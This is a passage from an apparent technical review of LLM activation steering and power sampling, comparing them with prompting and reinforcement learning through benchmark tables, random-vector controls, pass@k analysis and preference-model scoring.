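| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% | 97% | 30.5% | 25.7% |
| LLaMA-7B, steered | 45.1% | 94% | 42.3% | 28.8% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% | 99% | 32.5% | 27.8% |
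| Alpaca, steered | 66.6% | 98% | 65.1% | 31.9% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% | 93% | 51.5% | 33.3% |
| Vicuna, steered | 88.6% | 84% | 74.0% | 38.9% |

Evasion explains part of the gain in truthfulness on Vicuna and very little of it on Alpaca. If every uninformative answer counts as truthful, as "No comment" does, the share of Vicuna's answers that are both truthful and informative rises from about 48% to 72%. Evasive answers then account for about 9 of the 33 points gained in truthfulness on Vicuna, and about 2 of 34 on Alpaca. Li, Patel and colleagues found that stronger steering produced more replies of "I have no comment", and that the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose and then fell as the strength increased.

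On the multiple-choice questions, where the model ranks fixed answers and cannot avoid answering, accuracy rose by only 3 to 6 points. Much of the larger gain in free text may therefore come from more careful answering rather than a change in which answer the model ranks highest.

Still, some of the gain carried over to other tests. With the same vectors and settings, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on a multiple-choice form of TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The method adds the same offsets for every question, so the offsets can't contain the answers, and the facts must come from the model. This is decent evidence for latent ability, but it doesn't show that steering is the best way to reach it. When both methods used 5% of the TruthfulQA questions, putting the worked examples in the prompt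 scored 49.5% on the combined measure, steering scored 43.5%, and using both scored 51.4%.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, proposed a general programme of this kind, aimed at honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking as well. A later survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), divides the work into reading, which locates a concept in the activations, and control, which changes them. Xenos and colleagues retested this early type of vector on TruthfulQA with a newer model, Gemma-2-9B, and it raised the combined score only from 79.5% to 79.9%. Contrastive activation addition raised the score to 84.8% and their own method raised it to 92.2%, while a short instruction in the prompt lowered it to 71.9%.

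### Steering against prompting

For most traits, the obvious alternative to steering with a vector is to ask for the trait in the prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 500 concepts, using two sizes of Gemma 2. The model had to answer ordinary requests while working in a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A model judge gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall.

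Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths for each concept, chose one using half of the requests, and scored it on the other half. They also tested whether each method could detect a concept in existing text, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is chance. The steering scores below are averages over two layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
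| Light fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Classifier weights | 0.94 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

Prompting performed best, and its lead grew with model size. Classifier weights detect concepts about as well as any other method in the table, but they are nearly useless for steering and score lowest on it. A high classifier score, like the 83.3% on truthfulness, is therefore weak evidence that adding the same direction will change behaviour.

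The training data may have put the difference of averages at a disadvantage. A GPT model wrote the examples that contained the concept, while the examples without it came from Gemma itself and covered a wider range of requests. The vector would then include differences in style and topic, the kind of confound that Xenos and colleagues introduced deliberately. Sparse autoencoders may also be better than their scores suggest. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found in *Steering LLMs?* that sparse autoencoder features come close to LoRA on this benchmark if the researcher selects and labels them with supervision, although LoRA itself scored below prompting in the original results.

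These scores measure control rather than quality. If someone asks for a recipe, an unsteered answer scores close to zero because it doesn't mention the Golden Gate Bridge, although most people who wanted a recipe would prefer that answer. Wu and colleagues found that relevance fell steadily as steering strength increased, for every steering method. The overall score still rises at first because the unsteered answer gets no marks for the concept.

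*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) looked for a wider range of side effects. Its test suite, SteerScope, compares 23 methods on 15 measures, including mathematics, knowledge, social bias and resistance to harmful requests. The table below gives some of the results for the smaller Gemma model, as changes from the unsteered model's score on a scale from 0 to 2. The last column averages over requests in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

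| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Relevance lost, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.58 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.61 |

A-PSR, a recent method, trains its vectors and varies their strength from token to token. It beats prompting on both the amount of the concept produced and AxBench's overall score, but it reduces relevance more than four times as much. When Yang and colleagues averaged eleven kinds of side effect, no activation method on either model produced more of the concept than prompting without also doing more damage. That average weights every side effect equally, so someone who cared about only one might rank the methods differently. In other languages, the concept usually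 appeared about as strongly as in English, but the losses in relevance and fluency tended to be larger.

Xenos and colleagues narrowed the gap between steering and prompting on AxBench. On Gemma-2-9B, their steering method scored 0.84, compared with 0.48 for contrastive activation addition and 1.03 for prompting. It beat prompting on personality traits, emotions and TruthfulQA in all three models they tried. Prompting seems hardest to beat when the target is a topic, which is easy to name in an instruction.

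They also checked their model judge against people. Twenty-three raters scored 296 outputs from four steering methods and the unsteered model, using the judge's scale. The people and the judge ranked all five in the same order and gave the new method the same score, 1.01, although the judge was stricter about fluency. A quirk of the judge is therefore unlikely to have produced the ranking. But the raters also gave credit for including the concept, so the study doesn't show that people would prefer the steered answers if nobody had asked for the concept.

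### Vectors that should not work

As a control for their truthfulness result, Li, Patel and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B along random directions. This raised its combined score on TruthfulQA from 30.5% to 31.2%, while steering along the direction from false to true raised it to 42.3%. Both runs used the same nominal strength, but the random directions barely disturbed the model. The KL divergence between its steered and unsteered predictions was 0.02 with the random directions and 0.27 with the false-to-true direction. A critic could therefore say that any equally large disturbance would have raised the score.

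Raj's controls answer that objection. The score was the average probability that the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour, out of two options, and the real vectors moved it in the intended direction by 0.124, or 12.4 percentage points. For every setting, Raj made three kinds of dummy vector:

- A norm-matched vector points in a random direction and has the same length as the real one. It tests whether the size of the push is enough.
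- A label-shuffled vector comes from the same examples by the same calculation, but with the two answers swapped at random in about half of the pairs. It tests whether the text of the examples matters without the labels.
- A disruption-matched vector also points in a random direction, but Raj scaled it until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did, to within 10%. It tests whether disturbing the model is enough.

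All three control directions produced average gains close to zero, so the behaviour depends on the direction learned from the examples. The evidence is much weaker for contrastive decoding in image captioning, where random corrections did about as well as the real ones.

Individual random vectors can still help even when their average gain is zero. Raj drew 20 dummy vectors of each kind per setting and counted how often the real vector beat the 97.5th percentile of their gains. In one of the three comparisons, it did so at 72.5% of settings. At the other 30 or so settings, at least one of the 20 dummies matched or beat the real vector. Anyone who tried 20 random vectors and reported only the best would sometimes report a gain, which is the same problem as choosing a steering strength on the test questions.

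Reversing a vector provides another control. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved scores unrelated to the target concept. When they reversed the direction, those improvements disappeared or turned into losses. If mild disturbance were generally beneficial, the improvements would have remained. They suggest instead that concepts overlap inside the model, so steering towards one also shifts others, which can raise or lower their scores.

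### Letters or meanings

Comparing a steering vector with random vectors can show that its direction matters, but not what the direction represents. For example, a vector that made the model prefer the letter C would beat every random control on a test where C was always the right answer. This concern led Gao and colleagues to reassign the letters of multiple-choice options in their experiment.

The steering vectors came from prompts where A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". For each assignment of the letters, the experiment measured how far these vectors moved the model towards the original letter and towards the intended meaning. Each effect is the change in the log odds between two answers, minus the effect of random vectors.

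| Meanings of A, B and C | Shift towards old letter | Shift towards meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The second and third rows are the clearest test because all three letters change their meaning. In those rows, steering multiplied the odds of the old letter by about 20 and moved the model slightly away from the intended meaning. In the last three rows, one letter keeps its meaning, so some of the shift towards the intended meaning may be a shift towards that letter.

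Gao and colleagues then worked out which directions in the activations most affect the choice between letters. The part of the vector along those directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remainder produced 1.0%. A vector recorded at the end of the scenario, before the model had read the question and its lettered options, had almost no letter effect. Neither removing the letter-related part nor recording earlier gave a clean vector for the meaning, and removing that part did not make the model follow the meaning any better.

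The result depends on both the model and the dataset. In some tests, Qwen2.5-7B followed the meaning of the answer options more than their letters. Raj scored answers by meaning rather than by a fixed letter, which should cancel out a preference for one letter if the options were balanced.

Gains on multiple-choice questions often fail to appear in free text, which avoids the issue of answer letters. Gao and colleagues tested published vectors for three behaviours on open answers from two Llama 2 models. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but did not make the models refuse more in their open answers. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score but made the open answers more sycophantic. Three model judges scored the open answers, and on a sample of 180 their scores correlated at 0.93 with human scores.

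Raj ran a similar test on four models, with another model judge scoring each answer from 0 to 4:

| Behaviour | Steered away from it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering raised and lowered sycophancy as intended. It reduced refusal when steered down but did not increase it when steered up, which agrees with Gao and colleagues. Hallucination rose when steered in either direction, possibly because any disturbance made the models less accurate. Gao and colleagues had found that the hallucination vector increased made-up content in free text, but given Raj's result, that increase is weak evidence that the vector controls hallucination specifically.

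The same settings worsened performance outside the benchmarks Raj had protected. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by an average of 10 points, although with only 64 questions the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 conditions. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. In 12 of 288 comparisons, at least one answer never ended.

### A case where steering matches fine-tuning

Reasoning is a better test of quality because a correct answer is an improvement whatever the user's taste. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) studies syllogisms in which logic and common sense conflict. For example, "All flowers need water" and "Roses need water" don't imply that roses are flowers, but models tend to accept the argument because its conclusion is true.

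They wanted the model to treat the sentence as if it read "All X need Y". A fixed vector can't do this for every sentence, so they trained small networks to predict the activations for an abstract syllogism from those for an ordinary one. They then blended the prediction into several middle layers. The main score multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap in accuracy between syllogisms where logic and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. A model with 75% accuracy and a 30-point gap would score 52.5%.

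Averaged over six models, the score in English was 58.1% without steering, 72.0% with chain of thought (reasoning in words before answering), 95.9% with fine-tuning and 97.0% with steering. Steering's lead over fine-tuning comes entirely from Mistral-7B, and without that model both average about 97%. Maraia and colleagues also tested chain of thought and fine-tuning on only one of their three splits of the data. The score also overstates the change in accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B gained more than 40 points on the score but only 15 in plain accuracy.

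In English, steering raised accuracy on all six models above the level the unsteered models reach on abstract syllogisms, by 4% to 17%. If the models can already handle the logic but content interferes, as Maraia and colleagues conclude, steering should only bring accuracy up to that level. The likely reason for the extra gain is that the steering networks learned some of the logic themselves. Their training targets were abstract syllogisms that the model had judged correctly, matched to each example by validity, so the right answers shaped the training. The dataset has only 24 logical forms, and the splits were balanced by validity and not separated by form, so the networks had probably seen most of the test forms in training. Networks trained only on English raised the average score in six other widely used languages from 47.8% to 85.6%, which shows that they had not simply memorised English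 wording. But the experiment can't separate the ability the model already had from what the networks supplied.

Steering the model to ignore content also made it worse at recalling facts. Accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU fell as steering grew stronger, and fell more on factual subjects than on formal reasoning.

### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. Activation steering needs access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can't normally test it on the strongest commercial models. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) used larger open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B, in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They made an honesty vector from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake and either admitted it or deflected the question.

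Researchers compared adding the steering vector to every token with two selective methods, which act only when a token's activations fall on the dishonest side of a boundary. On MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model stays honest when told to deceive, the selective methods raised Llama's score from 53.6% to 81.2% and 75.5%, although the vector had not been made from that benchmark. With the same vector, they also raised the score of a copy of the model that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%.

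At this size, side effects depended heavily on the method. Steering every token lowered Llama's scores on MMLU and on two tests of general helpfulness, and made it repeat itself more in long conversations. One selective method largely avoided these losses, but the other did harm when steering Llama towards honesty, because the activations for many neutral prompts fell on the dishonest side of the boundary and the method steered them too.

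Even a clean gain in honesty can make a model worse at a task that requires deception. Herbster and colleagues had models play a version of *Among Us*, a game in which impostors win by deceiving the other players. When they steered only the impostors towards honesty, their share of wins fell from 51% to 5% with one selective method and to 20% with the other.

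## Repeated sampling: new answers, or the same answers more often

Repeated sampling is a check on the latent-ability explanation. It helps show whether a method raises accuracy by solving problems the unsteered model never solves or by solving the same problems more often.

### Counting what a model can solve

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ answers is correct, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Drawing exactly $k$ answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. Researchers usually draw a larger number $n$, count the correct answers $c$, and work out the chance that a random selection of $k$ answers includes a correct one:

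$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With two correct answers out of ten, pass@5 for that problem is $1-56/252$, or about 78%. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

A method that solves more problems than another with one try per problem can solve fewer with a hundred. Suppose a test has 100 problems. The unsteered model's chance of solving a problem on each try is 60% for the first 40 problems, 5% for the next 40, and zero for the last 20. Steering raises the chance to 95% for the first 40. Among the next 40, it raises the chance to 30% for half and lowers it to zero for the other half.

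| Tries per problem | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 44% |
| 10 | 56% | 59% |
| 100 | 80% | 60% |

The two curves cross between 10 and 100 tries. The steered model is the better choice for someone who wants a single answer, even though it can't solve any new problems and can no longer solve 20 that the unsteered model can.

Random guessing can produce a high pass@k when $k$ is large. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, it would give a pass@16 of 99%. On AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 tries. A high pass@k is convincing only if guesses rarely succeed or someone has checked the reasoning.

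### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, so it isn't steering, but it raises the same question, and power sampling is usually compared against it. In the version discussed here, the model attempts problems with known answers, a program marks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured pass@k before and after such training. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B, which was trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested on separate problems.

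| Training steps | Omni-MATH test, pass@1 | Omni-MATH test, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On MATH-500, the pretrained model solved about a third of the problems in one try and nearly all of them in 256. Training more than doubled single-try accuracy (pass@1) on both MATH-500 and Omni-MATH. Coverage, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256), did not rise on Omni-MATH and hardly changed on MATH-500. Most of the accuracy gain came in the first 150 steps, when coverage barely moved. On Omni-MATH, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Much of the lost coverage therefore came from later training that added little accuracy.

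The two models also solved largely the same problems. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the pretrained model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, and the pretrained model also solved all of those. In a subset of about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved 19 of those.

To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that each model solved. On grade-school word problems, the pretrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. The curves also crossed in programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass every test.

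Part of the lost coverage comes from reduced variety. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its next-token choices were as uncertain as the pretrained model's, its pass@k improved slightly but still fell behind the pretrained model's at large $k$. They also found that a model trained on a much stronger model's written solutions beat the pretrained model it started from at every $k$, so pass@k can detect new ability gained in training.

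Their conclusion that reinforcement learning adds no new ability is still too strong. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked the problems that a pretrained model had failed in all 256 tries. After training, the model could solve some of them but could no longer solve some others, so the total solved can fall despite real gains. Chance may account for some of the newly solved problems. If the model has a 0.2% success rate on a problem, it has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and a 40% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 tries without any training. The result of a second experiment is harder to attribute to chance. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the pretrained model's level on difficult benchmarks.

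The losses may fall mainly on problems that the pretrained model rarely solves. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) explains this with a simplified model of training. Reinforcement learning uses only sampled attempts, so it can settle on a common wrong approach before a rare correct one appears.

It can also be hard to tell a new ability from a latent one. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes 40 steps in a row about once in 7,500 tries, so 256 tries would probably all fail. At 95% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. On pass@256, this would look like a new ability, although the model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

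### How power sampling works

If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, a better sampling method might do the same without any training. Karan and Du tested this idea with power sampling, which aims to sample whole answers in proportion to their probability raised to a power $\alpha$, here 4. The method builds an answer in blocks:

1. The model writes the next 192 tokens at a temperature of $1/\alpha$, or 0.25.
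2. The sampler picks a random position anywhere in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the current block.
3. The sampler accepts the new version or keeps the old one, according to the rule below.
4. After ten rounds of rewriting, the sampler moves on to the next block, until the answer ends or reaches 3,072 tokens.

Let $x$ be the current text and $x'$ the rewritten one. The sampler accepts $x'$ with probability

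$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{p(x')^{\alpha}\,q(x\mid x')}{p(x)^{\alpha}\,q(x'\mid x)}\right),$$

where $p$ is the unsteered model's probability and $q(x'\mid x)$ is the probability of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. The terms in $q$ correct for the fact that the proposals already favour some texts over others.

At a proposal temperature of $1/\alpha$, the probabilities of the chosen tokens cancel out, so the ratio in the rule depends only on how confident the model was along each version. At each position, let $Z$ be the sum of $p(v)^{\alpha}$ over every token $v$ the model could have chosen. $Z$ is close to 1 when one option dominates and small when the probability is spread over many. The ratio is the product of the $Z$ values along the new text divided by their product along the old text.

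Suppose the old text includes a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, the new text includes one with probabilities of 50% each, and nothing else differs. The sampler accepts the change from old to new with probability $(0.5^4+0.5^4)/(0.9^4+0.1^4)$, or 19%, and would always accept the reverse change. Power sampling therefore favours lines of reasoning in which one token has a high probability at each step.

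Karan and Du estimate that rewriting makes the method generate 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, with ten rounds per block and an average answer of 679 tokens. By the same formula, the multiple grows in proportion to the answer's length and would reach 40 at the 3,072-token limit.

### What power sampling gained

Karan and Du tested two pretrained Qwen models and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, a small instruction-tuned model. The reinforcement-learning versions had been trained on MATH problems outside the test set. HumanEval measures programming, and the AlpacaEval score is a length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4-turbo, which also judges the responses.

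| Model and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B**, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 1.61 |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% | 2.88 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% | 2.38 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% | 5.29 |
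| Power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% | 8.59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% | 7.62 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct**, ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% | 14.82 |
| Low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% | 18.15 |
| Power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% | 17.65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% | 16.74 |

Power sampling beat low temperature in every reasoning comparison, by 3 to 8 points on MATH-500. Lowering the temperature alone accounted for most of power sampling's advantage over ordinary sampling on MATH-500. Some of the other differences are small for the size of the test. The GPQA set used here has 198 questions, so Qwen2.5-7B's 1.5-point gain over low temperature amounts to three questions.

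Power sampling compares less favourably with reinforcement learning than it first appears. Reinforcement learning led on mathematics and GPQA for the two Qwen models. Power sampling's largest lead, 59.8 points on HumanEval with Phi, is due in large part to a training run that barely improved Phi's mathematics and made its programming worse. The two Qwen models also have the same unsteered scores as each other on HumanEval and GPQA. This could be a coincidence or a copying error, and it makes the gains on those two benchmarks slightly less certain.

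On AlpacaEval, low temperature reduced Qwen2.5-7B's score and power sampling raised it, but for Phi, plain low temperature did better than power sampling. Karan and Du used a proposal temperature of 0.5 for this benchmark because it improved performance, so some of the gain from power sampling may come from tuning. The benchmark's everyday requests have no single correct answer, and the judge's preferences also affect the score.

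Karan and Du also plotted pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Power sampling scored higher than the unsteered model at small $k$, and the two curves met at large $k$. The reinforcement-learning model levelled off below both. Power sampling seems to have solved the same problems more often, without the loss of coverage that Yue and colleagues found after training. Karan and Du's similar curves for GPQA are much weaker evidence, because repeated guessing alone soon solves almost every problem in that benchmark.

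Faster versions soon followed. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) replaced the rewriting loop with short trial continuations from each promising token and cut the waiting time more than tenfold. They too attribute the gains to latent ability. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept the loop but concentrated the rewriting near tokens where the model was uncertain. Their method scored 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ran up to 12.6 times as fast as the original across their three benchmarks.

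### Whether the power distribution explains the gain

Talwar and colleagues doubt that these samplers work for the reason their inventors give. As they showed, practical versions fall far short of the power distribution and mostly keep the most probable drafts. To find out whether that was enough, they built a simpler method that makes no attempt to match the distribution. It writes 16 answers in parallel at low temperature, and after every 64 tokens it keeps the four most probable and copies them to replace the rest. They compared it with Power-SMC, a power sampler that also develops many partial answers at once. These are their scores on MATH-500:

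| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Keep the likeliest partial answers | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Likeliest finished answer, total probability | 62.6% | 75.9% | 43.8% |
| Likeliest finished answer, average per token | 67.2% | 77.0% | 43.8% |
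| Model trained to match the distribution | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

The simple selection method scored within a point of Power-SMC on all three models. With 500 problems, each score has a standard error of about two points, so a difference like 70.0% versus 70.6% is too small to tell the methods apart. On GPQA, however, selecting partial answers did worse than ordinary sampling on two of the three models. The table also includes only one of the power samplers. Talwar and colleagues examined Karan and Du's original algorithm by following its drafts over 400 rounds, and found that at high powers it behaved much like a search that accepts only more probable text. They did not compare its accuracy with the simple method's.

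Guo and colleagues provide some indirect support. Their sampler leaves out a correction that the exact method requires. The version that can rewrite any earlier part of the answer produced more probable outputs than the original sampler, and it was also their stronger version on mathematics and science.

The last row of the table gives results for models that Talwar and colleagues trained to match the power distribution closely. The pretrained Qwen model's answers degenerated into very short ones. The instruction-trained version, which had presumably learned how long an answer should be, got the best score in its column. On Phi, the trained model did worse than Power-SMC. A closer match therefore does not reliably give better answers.

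The degree of sharpening also matters. When Talwar and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct towards a power of 1.5, its pass@k at large $k$ rose above the unsteered model's, but higher powers lowered it. A plausible reason is that mild sharpening mostly removes improbable, incoherent text, leaving more samples for sound but uncommon solutions, while strong sharpening removes those solutions too.

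Training can avoid the collapse into short answers. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) also trained models towards the power distribution, but adjusted the weight of finished answers so that stopping early brought no advantage. On 200 MATH-500 problems, sampling at temperature 1, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 50.3% to 73.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in four tries rose from 82.0% to 88.5%. Lowering the untrained model's temperature gave 70.1% and 85.0%, so a fairer estimate of the gain from training is a few points on each measure.

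These two results may conflict less than they seem to. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues aimed for a sharpening power of 4, but estimated that a smaller model had absorbed a power of only about 2. If the larger model behaved similarly, its sharpening was fairly mild, like the sharpening that also raised coverage for Talwar and colleagues.

A sampler that matches the power distribution and one that simply keeps probable drafts both use only the model's own probabilities, so the extra correct answers from either sampler reflect something the model had already learned. The evidence for this is strongest on MATH-500, where the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B solved 96% of the problems within 256 tries. This reasoning does not extend to problems that a model fails hundreds of times.

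### Different baselines for the same model

Power sampling in Karan and Du's paper and Power-SMC in Talwar and colleagues' both gave Qwen2.5-7B a score of 70.6% on MATH-500. The gain over ordinary sampling was 20.8 points in one paper and 31.6 in the other, because the unsteered scores were 49.8% and 39.0%. The papers overlap on two models:

| Paper | Token limit | Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature | Phi, ordinary | Phi, low temperature |
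|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karan and Du | 3,072 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 40.0% | 47.8% |
| Talwar and colleagues | 1,564 | 39.0% | 63.1% | 38.9% | 41.7% |

The shorter length limit could explain the gap, since an answer that gets cut off counts as wrong. But the low-temperature scores for Qwen2.5-7B are almost equal, so this explanation works only if overlong answers occur mainly at temperature 1. That is possible, because a pretrained model tends to produce longer, less focused text at higher temperatures.

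Talwar and colleagues also switched off top-p and top-k, the usual filters that discard improbable tokens before sampling. Karan and Du do not mention a filter, but a widely used software library keeps only the 50 most probable tokens by default. If they used that default, it would have helped at temperature 1 and made almost no difference at 0.25, where improbable tokens are rarely sampled anyway. This fits the Qwen figures but not those for Phi, where the ordinary scores nearly agree and the low-temperature scores differ by six points.

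A third baseline suggests that prompts and marking matter too. Yue and colleagues measured 34.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest of the three. They allowed 16,384 tokens, used a temperature of 0.6 and filtered out improbable tokens, all of which should have raised the score. However, they gave the model no worked examples, and they noted that pretrained models often responded with badly formatted or nonsensical text. No one has varied these settings one at a time, so the cause of the gap between 49.8% and 39.0% is uncertain.

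Some of the 40 points that Qwen2.5-7B gained in the first 150 steps of reinforcement learning probably came from learning to present answers in a form the marking program could read. For this model, the low-temperature score is a steadier reference than the low baseline. Power sampling scored 7.8 points above the low-temperature score in one paper, and Power-SMC scored 7.5 points above it in the other.

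### Why the most probable answer can be wrong

Sharpening helps only to the extent that more probable answers are more often correct. Length is one reason they may not be, since total probability favours short answers whatever their quality. When Talwar and colleagues chose among several finished answers from the pretrained Qwen model, picking the one with the highest total probability gave 62.6%, slightly below a single low-temperature answer. Picking the one with the highest average probability per token gave 67.2%.

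A correct answer can also lose because the model can reach it in several ways. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) observes that sharpening whole texts makes different lines of reasoning compete, even when they lead to the same answer. Suppose three solutions reach the right answer with a probability of 15% each, one flawed solution has 30%, and many rare errors share the remaining 25%. The right answer leads by 45% to 30%, so a majority vote over ordinary samples would find it. Sharpening with a power of 4 gives weights of $3\times0.15^4\approx0.0015$ for the right answer and $0.3^4=0.0081$ for the wrong one, so the right answer's share falls to about 16%.

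Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this kind of failure in practice. They drew eight ordinary answers per problem from three recent models and compared an equal vote with one that weighted each answer according to the power distribution. The weighted vote scored lower for all three models on both an olympiad mathematics benchmark and a physics benchmark. The largest drop was in mathematics for Nemotron, a 4-billion-parameter model, which scored 34.1% with the equal vote and 15.7% with the weighted one. A single ordinary answer from Nemotron scored 21.5%, so on these problems the most probable answers were worse than ones taken at random.

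However, the weighting raised two of the three models' scores by one to two points on programming problems, where the vote picked the answer most similar to the others.

The total probability of correct answers can even rise while the vote gets worse. In a typical case, Yang and colleagues found that sharpening raised the average share of probability on correct answers from 43.3% to 46.4%. On the same problems, the right answer went from leading the strongest wrong one by an average of 13.2 points to trailing it by 7.2. Pass@k for independent samples depends only on the probability of a correct answer, so it would not have shown this decline.

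A fixed power also has very unequal effects. If one answer is 2.7 times as probable as another, a power of 4 makes it about 55 times as probable. If it is 1,000 times as probable, the ratio becomes a trillion, and that answer alone decides the vote. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced each answer's probability with its rank among the eight and limited how much weight the top answers could gain. Their version beat the equal vote in five of nine comparisons, tied in one, and lost the other three by no more than about a point.

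## Studies of the raters: what people and preference models reward

Repeated sampling is a useful check only when a program can tell whether an answer is right. Pictures, stories and everyday conversation have no single correct answer, so studies of steering in these areas depend on raters. A higher rating may mean the output is better, or only that steering produced more of something raters reward.

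### How a preference model scores an image

People are too slow and expensive to rate every image in a large comparison, so researchers train preference models to predict their choices. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, collected 798,090 choices between two images for the same prompt, most of them from image generators. They then retrained part of CLIP, a model that turns an image and a text into vectors and measures how similar the vectors are. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scaled similarities of two images to the prompt, the retrained model, HPS v2, predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

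$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}}.$$

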